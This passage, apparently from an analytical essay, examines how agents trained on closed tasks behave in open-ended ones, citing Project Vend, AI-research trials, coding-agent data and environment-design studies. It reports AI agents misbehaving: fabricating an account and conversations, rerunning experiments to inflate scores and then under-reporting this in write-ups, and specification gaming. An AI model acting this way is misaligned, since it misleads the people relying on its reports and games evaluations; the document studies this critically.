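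Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, then helped Anthropic set up a real shop, a small refrigerator with a self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money.

Some of its errors resembled those in the simulator. Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer.

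In the simulator, a formula determines what customers buy, but the real customers, Anthropic's employees, could negotiate. They talked Claudius into discounts and asked for tungsten cubes, which it priced without research and sold at a loss. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

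An employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. Claudius agreed, described the problem well, and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests, and also blames its limited tools and memory. Training in a closed shop game is a less likely cause, because giving away stock would have lowered the score.

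Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a period with newer models and better tools, in which weeks with losses largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became more realistic. Claudius had been able to search the web from the start, so part of the problem was that it didn't search at the right moments.

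Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO", another agent built on the same model, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Anthropic thinks the two agents had the same blind spots.

The agents came closest to encountering an unmentioned house rule when an employee proposed fixing the price of January's onions in advance. The manager drew up terms under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price, and neither agent objected. Another employee then told them about a 1958 US law that bans onion futures, and the manager canceled the plan. Most human shopkeepers wouldn't know this law either, but a cautious one might have asked whether such an unusual contract was legal before offering terms.

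Several things could explain the improvement in profits. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. People also prevented some failures, since Claudius couldn't pay for anything without a human, and the project's overseers had to step in when it announced that an employee had been elected as the real CEO. But many customers were trying to trick Claudius, which made the job harder than running an ordinary office shop.

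Simulated shops have become more demanding since then. Vending-Bench 2 lasts for a simulated year, and its Arena version puts several agents in competition (*AutoVend*, 2026). Competitors can do things the designer didn't plan, but a law, such as the ban on onion futures, will still matter only if somebody programs it in.

### Research with and without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model's input data has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and access to the internet. The original authors graded the two resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores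 of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to rented machines that kept crashing. Most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't fix. The agents also started with ideas similar to the human authors', but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that type could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

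The agents had reason to think their work was failing, because an AI reviewer read their drafts over about 15 rounds and never accepted one. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. However, the reviews were too mild, usually giving a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright. The task also required a paper, so an agent could not abstain if it had found nothing worth publishing.

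Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw much the same failures. The main difference was how the agents used their budgets. Sol spent all its money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, while the Opus agents left more than half of their money unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They acknowledge this in the paper and in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and have released much of the underlying material so that others can check their interpretation.

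*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which agents had a score to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized processors to invent a better way of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for training speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable's method brought no real improvement.

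Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. In the transcripts, both agents recognized that rerunning experiments this way would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Overconfidence in their methods therefore doesn't fully explain the inflated results.

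Sol behaved better in Kirgis and colleagues' test. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The Opus agents also did no significant cheating. This may be because training on scored tasks teaches a model to push up a score when there is one, and a paper judged as a whole offers no such target. But the tests used different instructions and only a few runs, so this is only a hypothesis.

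An agent working toward a score can still do useful work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable set a record for quickly training a small image classifier, though it also exploited the wording of the task. The testers averaged 200 runs of each solution, which cut the random error by a factor of about 14 compared with a single run, so Fable had little to gain from luck.

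Newer models have overcome at least one weakness, the failure to improve with practice. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch experiment in which leading models didn't get better at a complex board game even after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten attempts. But on Epoch's own research task, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably seen it in their training data.

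### How often coding agents ask

Coding agents ask more questions than we would expect if closed training had removed the habit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic JS, a software company, puts the rates on these tasks at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

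These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
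| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

At least one widely used agent, Claude, asks questions, and it asks more when the work is harder. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so these figures don't show what training on closed tasks alone would produce.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of whether they were the right ones. One of Matsnev's agents asked questions about half of the incomplete requests, but also about many complete ones. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. In nearly a third of interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, which suggests that they often knew something the agent had failed to ask about.

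Users also make an agent look more reliable than it would be alone. If an agent makes a serious mistake in ten out of 100 tasks and its user catches eight, the finished work contains two mistakes instead of the ten an unsupervised agent would have left. Anthropic estimates that 73% of the actions agents take through its public API have some human involvement, and that only 0.8% are irreversible.

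Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much the user matters in agentic coding. Across about 400,000 sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users of at least intermediate skill. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' reached verified success. These comparisons adjust for the kind and value of the task, but experts may differ from novices in other ways. Verified success means there was evidence such as passing tests, since Anthropic couldn't see whether the code worked later.

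### Agents that did well

Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a similar agent, using the older Opus 4.6, built and released an iPhone app by itself. OpenAI has gone further and used GPT-5.6 Sol to run the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* notes that the prompt was fairly underspecified. In *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who explained that Sol had done a job that used to need skilled employees, though it hadn't rebuilt the company's infrastructure or data from scratch. Mowshowitz considers the achievement "impressive but overstated".

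*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI is doing some of the work. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. A company can benefit this much from agents that couldn't finish a good paper alone, because its researchers can choose the questions and discard the bad results.

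METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is unusual in having a randomized comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable group matched the Opus group's final result in about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the newer model is more useful on a task with a fixed score and a person in charge.

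Models do less well in tests of ordinary office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the latest models also fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

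### Other explanations for the failures

Swift learned to fly in one simulator, so its trouble with bright light is fairly easy to connect to its training. Language models go through many kinds of training, so their failures have many possible causes. For example, a software bug kept crashing one of Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and the agent lost part of its working memory in each of the 14 automatic resets that followed. The agents' poor use of time may come from training on human writing, since a person can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Many people would also fail some of these tasks, and none of the trials gave human beginners the same job under the same conditions.

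Selective publication is a further problem. Companies decide which of their successes to announce, and a strange contract for onions makes a better story than a week of ordinary snack sales. Anthropic described the failures of its own shop in some detail but didn't report the number of ordinary transactions, so readers can't tell how common the failures were. Kirgis and colleagues point out a similar problem with AI-written papers. A developer can submit many for peer review, announce the one that is accepted and never mention the rest.

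None of these trials gave a model the same open-ended job under equal supervision before and after training on closed tasks. That comparison would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the training from other causes.

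## Experiments in environment design: varying the worlds

Such comparisons are much easier in simulation, where researchers can train one agent in many different worlds and another in a narrow set, then test both in worlds neither has seen. If narrow training makes agents brittle, broader training should help. It is less obvious whether the benefit extends to things the designer never thought to vary.

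### A different world in every episode

The simplest method is domain randomization. The designer lists the simulator features that might differ from the real world, gives each a range, and draws new values at random for every episode. For a robot arm, these might include the friction of the table, the weight of the objects, the color of the lighting, and the delay between a command and the movement. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim as a policy that performs well on average across all the values.

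Random values can also teach an agent to work out what kind of world it is in. Suppose an arm has to push a cup to the middle of a table. Only a hard push moves the cup on a rough table, but on a smooth one a gentle push is enough and a hard push sends the cup over the far edge. An arm that trains only on rough tables learns to push hard at once. If half the tables are smooth but look the same as the rough ones, always pushing hard or always pushing gently succeeds half the time. An arm with memory can push gently first, then push hard if the cup hasn't moved, and training reinforces this strategy because it always works.

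The gentle push is a simple form of caution, because it tests the table without risking the cup. The arm learns it for the same reason an agent would learn elimination if the right label changed every round of the guessing game. But the arm has learned caution only about friction. If somebody has glued the cup to the table, the arm will still follow its gentle push with a hard one, because in training a cup that didn't move always meant a rough table.

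Random draws also produce some kinds of world very rarely. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, blocks scattered at random on a grid hardly ever line up into corridors, so an agent learns to walk around obstacles but gets almost no practice at mazes.

### Three mazes

Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing the levels more deliberately, an approach they call unsupervised environment design. The designer still supplies an environment with adjustable parameters, such as the positions of the walls and the goal, but an algorithm decides which settings to use. A generator proposes a level, the agent plays it, and the algorithm estimates the agent's regret:

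regret = best achievable score − agent's score

The agent then trains mainly on levels where its regret is high. As it improves, its regret on those levels falls, and the generator has to find others.

Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point and the generator can choose between three mazes:

| Maze | Best achievable average | Agent's average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room with the goal in view | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
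| Long winding maze | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random selection would spend two thirds of the training on mazes from which the agent learns nothing. A generator designed only to make the agent fail would always pick the maze with the walled-in goal. A generator that maximizes regret picks the winding maze, which the agent could solve but usually doesn't.

An agent that trains only on solvable levels never learns to give up on some tasks. Adding mazes with a walled-in goal wouldn't help by itself, because searching until time runs out and stopping at once both score 0. If a futile search lost half a point and stopping lost nothing, an agent that kept searching would have a regret of 0.5, and a generator that favors high regret would be more likely to propose such mazes. Regret-based training can therefore make use of impossible levels, but only if stopping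 scores better than failing.

### A generator and two players

The best achievable score is usually unknown. PAIRED, developed by Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second agent. The generator builds a level, and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best score minus the main agent's average. Training rewards the generator and the second agent for raising this estimate and the main agent for lowering it.

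Both agents fail on an impossible level, so the generator gets no reward. If faster solutions score higher, the generator gets the most reward from the easiest level that the rival can solve and the main agent can't. The levels therefore start simple and become harder as the main agent improves.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on mazes that people had designed. Each percentage covers five trained agents with ten attempts each:

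| Method of choosing training levels | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |
| Making the agent fail | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, but its agents still failed most of the time. The tests used the same rules and kinds of blocks as training, so they show that an agent can handle unlikely arrangements of familiar parts.

Decision theory includes three rules for people who know what might happen but not how likely it is: treat every possibility as equally likely, prepare for the worst, or minimize the most they could regret. Dennis and colleagues show that these rules correspond to the three methods in the table. The regret rule goes back to Savage, who also devised the example of the cook and the sixth egg.

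Minimizing the largest regret can make an agent cautious about rare events. In the earlier airplane example, carrying spare fuel loses 1 point, and having to divert without it loses 1,000. If only one flight in 10,000 diverts, spare fuel prevents an average loss of only 0.1 points, so an agent trained on random flights would learn to leave it behind. But the largest possible regret is 999 points for leaving the fuel behind and 1 point for carrying it. A policy that minimizes its largest regret therefore carries the fuel, however rare diversions are.

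This property is attractive, but it depends on the simulator being able to produce a diversion. PAIRED is also guaranteed to reach such a policy only if training settles at a point where none of the three networks can do better by changing, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training may not do so.

### Replaying and editing levels

Prioritized level replay does not use the rival. In the version that DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the algorithm keeps an archive of the levels with the highest estimated regret. Sometimes the agent trains on a level from the archive. Otherwise, the algorithm tests the agent on a new random level. If the new level's estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new level replaces the lowest one. Another method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to existing levels, such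 as adding or removing a block, and keeps the edited levels that have high estimated regret.

Without a rival, these methods commonly estimate regret by measuring how far the agent's predictions of its score were from the result. This can be misleading, because predictions are also wrong on levels that depend on luck, where there is nothing to learn. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that exact regret cannot be calculated in complex environments, since that requires the best possible policy.

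In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue that existing estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, a problem that gets worse in larger environments. They propose a better estimate and a generator that gets more frequent feedback on the levels it builds. Together, these consistently beat earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

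Choosing levels selectively can also backfire, because it changes the mix of situations the agent learns from. *DRED* (2024) compared selective with random choice on the 16 Procgen games. In three games, selective choice didn't improve scores on new levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In one of them, Miner, adding more training levels didn't solve the problem. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how the levels affect what the agent learns while the agent's behavior affects which levels come next, so the agent has to keep adapting to a changing mix of levels.

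### Learning the rules during play

DeepMind tried varied training on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D playground. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) combined generated landscapes with goals such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent". After training on 700,000 different games, their agent earned at least some reward on every test level that people could solve. It also played passable games of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, although it had never trained on capture the flag.

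Stooke and colleagues describe some of these games as far outside the training distribution, but they were new combinations of a fixed set of parts. Objects came in three colors and four shapes, and goals could refer only to a short list of relations, such as near, on, seeing and holding. The agent also received a description of its goal, so it never had to work out the goal for itself.

The Adaptive Agents Team made this harder by adding hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they came close together, leaving a purple cube. The new version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. In training, the agent, AdA, got between one and six tries at each task. The room reset after every try, but AdA kept its memory of the earlier ones. It could therefore experiment on the first try and use what it found on the next, and training rewarded it for learning to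 do so.

AdA's network weights stayed fixed during the test, so any improvement had to come from its memory. AdA improved with extra tries on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It also improved about as quickly as people did on 30 tasks the team designed by hand, although the people reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end. AdA tried different combinations, found one that worked, then carried it out more efficiently on later tries.

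These experiments strongly support the idea that varied training teaches exploration if the agent has memory. Networks that could look back at stored experience learned to adapt, but an ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress its past into a single running summary, did not. Agents also did better when they trained on a more varied pool of 25 billion tasks rather than 200 million. Prioritized level replay worked much better here than selecting tasks at random.

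However, AdA did not explore especially cautiously. A dead end wasted at most 40 seconds, so AdA could safely try every combination, which would be dangerous in a chemistry laboratory.

AdA also failed a few tasks that people could solve. One required it to use one object as a tool to move another, which the team says was extremely rare in XLand. AdA coped with new rules that had the same form as those in training, but it did not work out a kind of solution it had hardly ever practiced. A few hand-made tasks can't settle the dispute about how far the benefits of varied training extend, but they fit the more pessimistic view of Lehman and colleagues better than the hope that general methods of finding things out would carry over to anything.

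### Tens of millions of physics puzzles

DeepMind did not release the code for XLand. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) provides an open alternative that generates two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. It can produce a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap. In every puzzle, the agent has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from anything red.

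Matthews and colleagues trained agents on tens of millions of generated puzzles and tested them on 74 designed by people. The agents solved most of the small ones without practice, but progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. An agent trained only on the car puzzle never reached the target in a billion steps, because the car has to back away to gain speed and the scoring penalizes moving away. An agent with varied training solved it about 5% of the time at the first encounter, and reliably after a little practice. Such gains were rare, as varied training made a previously unsolvable puzzle solvable in only two of the 74 cases.

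Kinetix also casts doubt on the methods for choosing levels. In preliminary experiments, prioritized level replay and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization. Matthews and colleagues suggest that such methods had looked good partly because researchers tested them in very limited environments. They had more success with a simpler measure, called learnability:

p × (1 − p)

where p is the agent's success rate on the level. In the example with three mazes, this gives 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the winding maze and 0 for the other two. It doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable score, but it works only when every attempt either succeeds or fails.

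Like regret, learnability filters out all unsolvable puzzles. The generator in Kinetix also discards any puzzle that would be solved if the agent did nothing. Both filters are reasonable because neither kind of puzzle teaches the agent to control anything. But together they leave a training set in which every puzzle has a solution and requires the agent to act.

In one experiment, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape permanently out of reach. The trained agent moved toward it and tried to stay as close as possible. Training had included a small reward for getting closer, so this was the highest-scoring behavior available. The agent had no way to report that the task was impossible, so the experiment can't show whether it could have recognized that it was.

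### Practicing indoors

The results above favor training in more varied worlds, but Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents sometimes do better when they train in a more predictable world than the one they will face. They compare this to learning tennis indoors, where a player can master the strokes without dealing with wind.

Researchers built small versions of *Pac-Man*, *Pong* and *Breakout* and calculated the probability of every possible change from one position to another. They then added random noise to these probabilities, which allowed events that were impossible in the original games, such as a ghost in *Pac-Man* jumping to a distant square. They trained one agent in the original game and another in the noisy version, then tested both in the noisy version.

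The experiments covered 60 variations of the games, including the versions without noise. There were 33 of *Pac-Man*, 18 of *Pong* and nine of *Breakout*. They differed in the layout of the board, the amount of noise and the behavior of the ghosts or the opposing paddle. In many of them, the agent that had trained without noise scored higher. It also scored higher in some games with more natural changes, such as a *Pong* opponent that behaved differently.

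The size of the effect is hard to judge because Bono and colleagues plot average reward but give no overall figure for the gain. They report that the differences are statistically significant, with p below 0.001, but each curve averages 500 agents. With two groups that large, a difference of about a fifth of the standard deviation across agents would reach this level. They describe the advantage as smaller in the changed versions of *Pong*.

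They explain this by the situations the agents explored during training. When both agents had tried mostly the same moves in the same positions, the one trained without noise tended to do better, perhaps because it could learn the game more easily. When their experience differed more, the agent trained with noise tended to win. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) quotes Bono, who compares this to a player who practices only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

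The correlation between this difference in experience and the advantage of noisy training was 0.43 in *Pac-Man* and 0.26 in *Pong*, so exploration explains only part of the pattern. The formula in the conference paper reverses the sign of this advantage, which would contradict the explanation. The formula in an earlier version, *Look Around!* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024), is consistent with the explanation.

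### Does predictable training beat variety?

If an agent trained in the quiet game does better in the noisy game than an agent trained there, the second agent must have failed to find the best policy for the noisy game. The indoor-training effect is therefore about how well agents learn, and it doesn't mean ignoring the noise is the right way to play.

Several details of the experiment probably made the noise harder to learn from. The agents trained for only 1,000 games. Their learning rate stayed fixed at 5%, so unusual events kept disturbing their estimates late in training. The researchers drew new noise before each game, which makes the noisy condition resemble domain randomization. But the agents chose each move from the current position alone and couldn't remember how the ghosts had behaved a moment earlier, so they couldn't adapt to the variation, unlike AdA in its rooms or the arm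 that tests the table.

Bono and colleagues also tested DQN, which uses a neural network instead of a table of values, and reported a similar pattern in *Pac-Man*. That makes the result more general, although they did not test agents with memory.

The two kinds of result may be compatible if the order of training matters. PAIRED and prioritized level replay tend to start with simple levels and move on to complex ones. An agent could likewise learn the basic game without noise before training with it. Bono and colleagues did not try this combination. In a video about the paper, also called *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono and Madan (2025) say they don't yet know how to design the best training environments on purpose.

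Quiet training works best when the noisy world leads the agent into the same situations as the quiet one. For open-ended uncertainty, the exception matters more than the effect, because a hazard that nobody listed is likely to create situations the agent has never explored, and quiet training tends to do worse in those cases.

### The generator's own list

Varied worlds can teach an agent to explore, remember what it finds and change its approach. AdA, the best example, does much more than memorize solutions. But almost all the evidence comes from tests within the range of the generator that made the training worlds. Matthews and colleagues note that their generator can produce all of their hand-designed puzzles. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the goal of unsupervised environment design as an agent that generalizes across all possible settings of the parameters, but somebody still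 has to choose those parameters.

A set of training tasks can be enormous and still omit ordinary situations. XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks, for example, include none in which the goal changes halfway through or another player lies about the rules.

More variety could even strengthen an unhelpful assumption that holds in all the training worlds. An agent that trains on a million different puzzles, all solvable, has more reason to expect a solution than an agent that trains on ten. Mythos 5 used this kind of reasoning when it argued that its hacking exercise had to be solvable. None of the experiments here tested for this effect, and they measured scores rather than confidence, so we don't know whether an agent like AdA is any better than a narrowly trained one at recognizing a task it can't do.

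Another AI system could extend the list. *SPADE* (2026) cites Hughes and colleagues' argument that progress levels off once a system has exhausted its environment's parameters. It also describes OMNI, which uses a model trained on broad data to select tasks that are both learnable and interesting. A language model trained on text about house rules could add them to a game even if the game's designer had never heard of them. The agent would then meet a wider range of surprises, but only those that the language model generated and that passed the tests for a working, solvable game.

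## Experiments in environment design: rewarding agents for stopping, asking and admitting doubt

More varied worlds change the situations an agent encounters, but usually not how it is scored. In Kinetix, for example, an agent that recognized an impossible puzzle could not report it and gained nothing by stopping. Designers can also add an action, such as asking for help, or change the reward so that the agent benefits from admitting doubt. These changes often work on the kinds of task an agent trains on, but there is much less evidence that the agent stays cautious on unfamiliar ones.

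### Asking for help with a picture of a boot

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built a game in which an agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn 1 point if right and nothing if wrong. The eleventh always earns a quarter of a point. The researchers call it asking for help, but to the agent it is just another numbered action.

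After training on digits, the agent was shown pictures of clothing, such as a boot. The eleventh action was a sensible choice, since it had always earned a reward. A standard agent, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward, chose it for about 2% of these pictures. Its network had never seen clothing, so its estimates for the ten digits were unreliable, and only one of them had to exceed 0.25 for the agent to pick a digit instead.

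The cautious agent uses many networks instead of one. Each learns the same digits from a different random starting point, so the networks agree about digits but often disagree about boots. Suppose three networks are shown a boot and estimate the reward for answering "7" at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. They all estimate the reward for asking for help at 0.25, because that reward never depended on the picture. An agent that uses the average estimate for "7", 0.4, answers "7", while one that uses the lowest, 0.1, asks for help.

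The full method repeatedly draws N networks, finds the k under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy against those. The most pessimistic version, with k = 1 and N = 20, asked for help with 89% of clothing pictures, 68% of letters and only 2% of new digits. The letters it mistook for digits were mostly ones that look like digits, such as O and S.

The agent reached these high rates when it worked out a separate policy for each picture. When it had to find one policy for all the pictures, it asked for help with only 29% of the clothing and 6% of the letters. A network that gives a low estimate for one picture may give a high one for another, so preparing for the worst network makes less difference across thousands of pictures.

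The agent had to learn which action was safe, and it could learn that this depends on the situation. In another version of the game, help was sometimes unavailable, and asking for it at those times lost more than a point. The pessimistic agents asked only when help was available. When it wasn't, they tended to name digits for which a mistake was penalized less. But an agent needs experience to learn what is safe. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digits for training, pessimism did not make the agent ask for help more often, because it hadn't yet learned that asking is reliably rewarded.

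Mohammedalamen and colleagues also built a small driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, but in the test they appeared on the road itself. Ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the pessimistic ones slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the pessimistic agents' networks had generalized from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, which was enough to make those agents slow down.

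This caution carried over to things the agent had never seen. It partly answers the complaint by Lehman and colleagues that a network will treat a strange mushroom like the most similar thing it knows, because an agent with several networks can notice when they disagree. EDE used the same kind of signal to seek out unfamiliar levels during training, whereas this agent used it to act cautiously. However, the agent knew exactly how the new world would respond to its actions, and only the rewards were uncertain. The method also requires an exact calculation over every state, which is impossible in a large environment. And it can't help if all the networks make the same mistake, as they might if every training level rewarded running to the right.

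### Learning whether novelty is good or bad

The designer chose how pessimistic those agents would be, but Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, let agents learn their attitude to unfamiliar things from experience. Two urns each hold ten colored marbles, and the agent chooses one urn and gets a random marble from it. Green marbles earn 1 point, red ones lose 1 and white ones are worth nothing.

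They first trained 20 agents on these three colors. A separate top-level policy then learned to choose an urn in games that also included blue marbles. It could see only the average and the spread of the 20 agents' estimates, so it could learn what tended to happen when the agents disagreed but had little chance to learn about blue marbles in particular. In the test, some urns held yellow marbles, which neither the 20 agents nor the top-level policy had seen before.

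The agent avoided urns with yellow marbles if blue marbles had lost points in training, and preferred them if blue marbles had earned points. When it had learned to avoid these urns, it did so more often the more yellow marbles they held. The same thing happened in a grid world where the agent collected marbles: agents with good experiences of novelty picked up more of the unfamiliar gray marbles than agents with bad experiences. The wary agents also collected slightly fewer green marbles because they steered around the gray ones.

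The attitude carried over to a new color, although novelty in both training and testing always meant a new color of marble. The result also suggests that a closed environment could teach an agent to approach unfamiliar objects instead of being cautious, if every unfamiliar object in training turns out to be useful. Hacking exercises may work like this, since an unexpected machine is often there to lead the player to the flag. This is only a possibility, because Grau-Moya and colleagues did not test language models.

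They used a different method to make agents wary of ordinary chance. During training, they multiplied the probability of each outcome by e^(βV), where V is the value the agent gives that outcome, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. With β = −1, an urn with five green and five red marbles produces a red one 88% of the time. An agent trained on these skewed odds prefers a certain 0 points to a fair gamble between +1 and −1. An agent can learn this caution about known odds without becoming wary of yellow marbles.

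### When a guess is worth the risk

Under pass-or-fail marking, a language model loses nothing by guessing. The simplest remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with c = 3 and 90% with c = 9.

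An agent that can ask a mentor should be even more confident before it acts alone. Suppose the mentor always knows the answer, but each question subtracts *a* points for the mentor's time. Asking is then worth 1 − *a* points, so the agent should act alone only if *p* is above 1 − *a* ÷ (1 + *c*). If a question subtracts half a point, this threshold is 50% when mistakes carry no penalty, 95% when a mistake loses 9 points and 99.5% when it loses 99.

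Both rules depend on a good estimate of p. An agent may estimate its chance of winning at 95% when a possible rule change has reduced it to 84%. With c = 9, it goes ahead and loses 0.6 points on average. The penalty gives the agent a reason to be careful but no information that the rules might change.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers also suits only one level of risk. A user with a medical question may want more certainty than someone writing a quiz. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. If the target is t, they set the penalty to t ÷ (1 − t), so that answering has a positive expected reward only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

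Another team had already tried this and found that their model behaved the same whatever the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to GRPO, which subtracts the average score for a group of attempts from each score and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four attempts are wrong and two say "I don't know". With a target of 50%, the scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0. With a target of 90%, they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. After both steps, each set becomes −1, −1, +1 and +1, so the larger penalty doesn't change the training signal.

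He and colleagues removed the division. That alone made training unstable, because a few questions with very high targets could dominate the updates, so they also scaled down the rewards for high targets, gently at first and more strongly later in training.

On average over eight benchmarks, a small model trained this way declined to answer about 19% of questions when the target was 10%, and about 49% when the target was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target. When it had to answer every question, it was about as accurate as a model with ordinary training.

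The training questions came from competition mathematics and HotpotQA, so the other benchmarks give some idea of how well the skill carries over. He and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell short of the target, averaged over targets from 0% to 90%. The largest possible shortfall is 45 points. These are the results for a larger model:

| Benchmark | Ordinary RL | Training with targets |
|---|---|---|
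| AIME (competition mathematics) | 22.1 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 10.8 points | 7.2 points |
| SimpleQA-Verified (obscure facts) | 37.2 points | 36.8 points |

The model was no longer overconfident in mathematics, but on obscure facts it was nearly as overconfident as before when it chose to answer. Its overall score on the obscure facts improved because it answered fewer of those questions.

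### Scoring stated confidence

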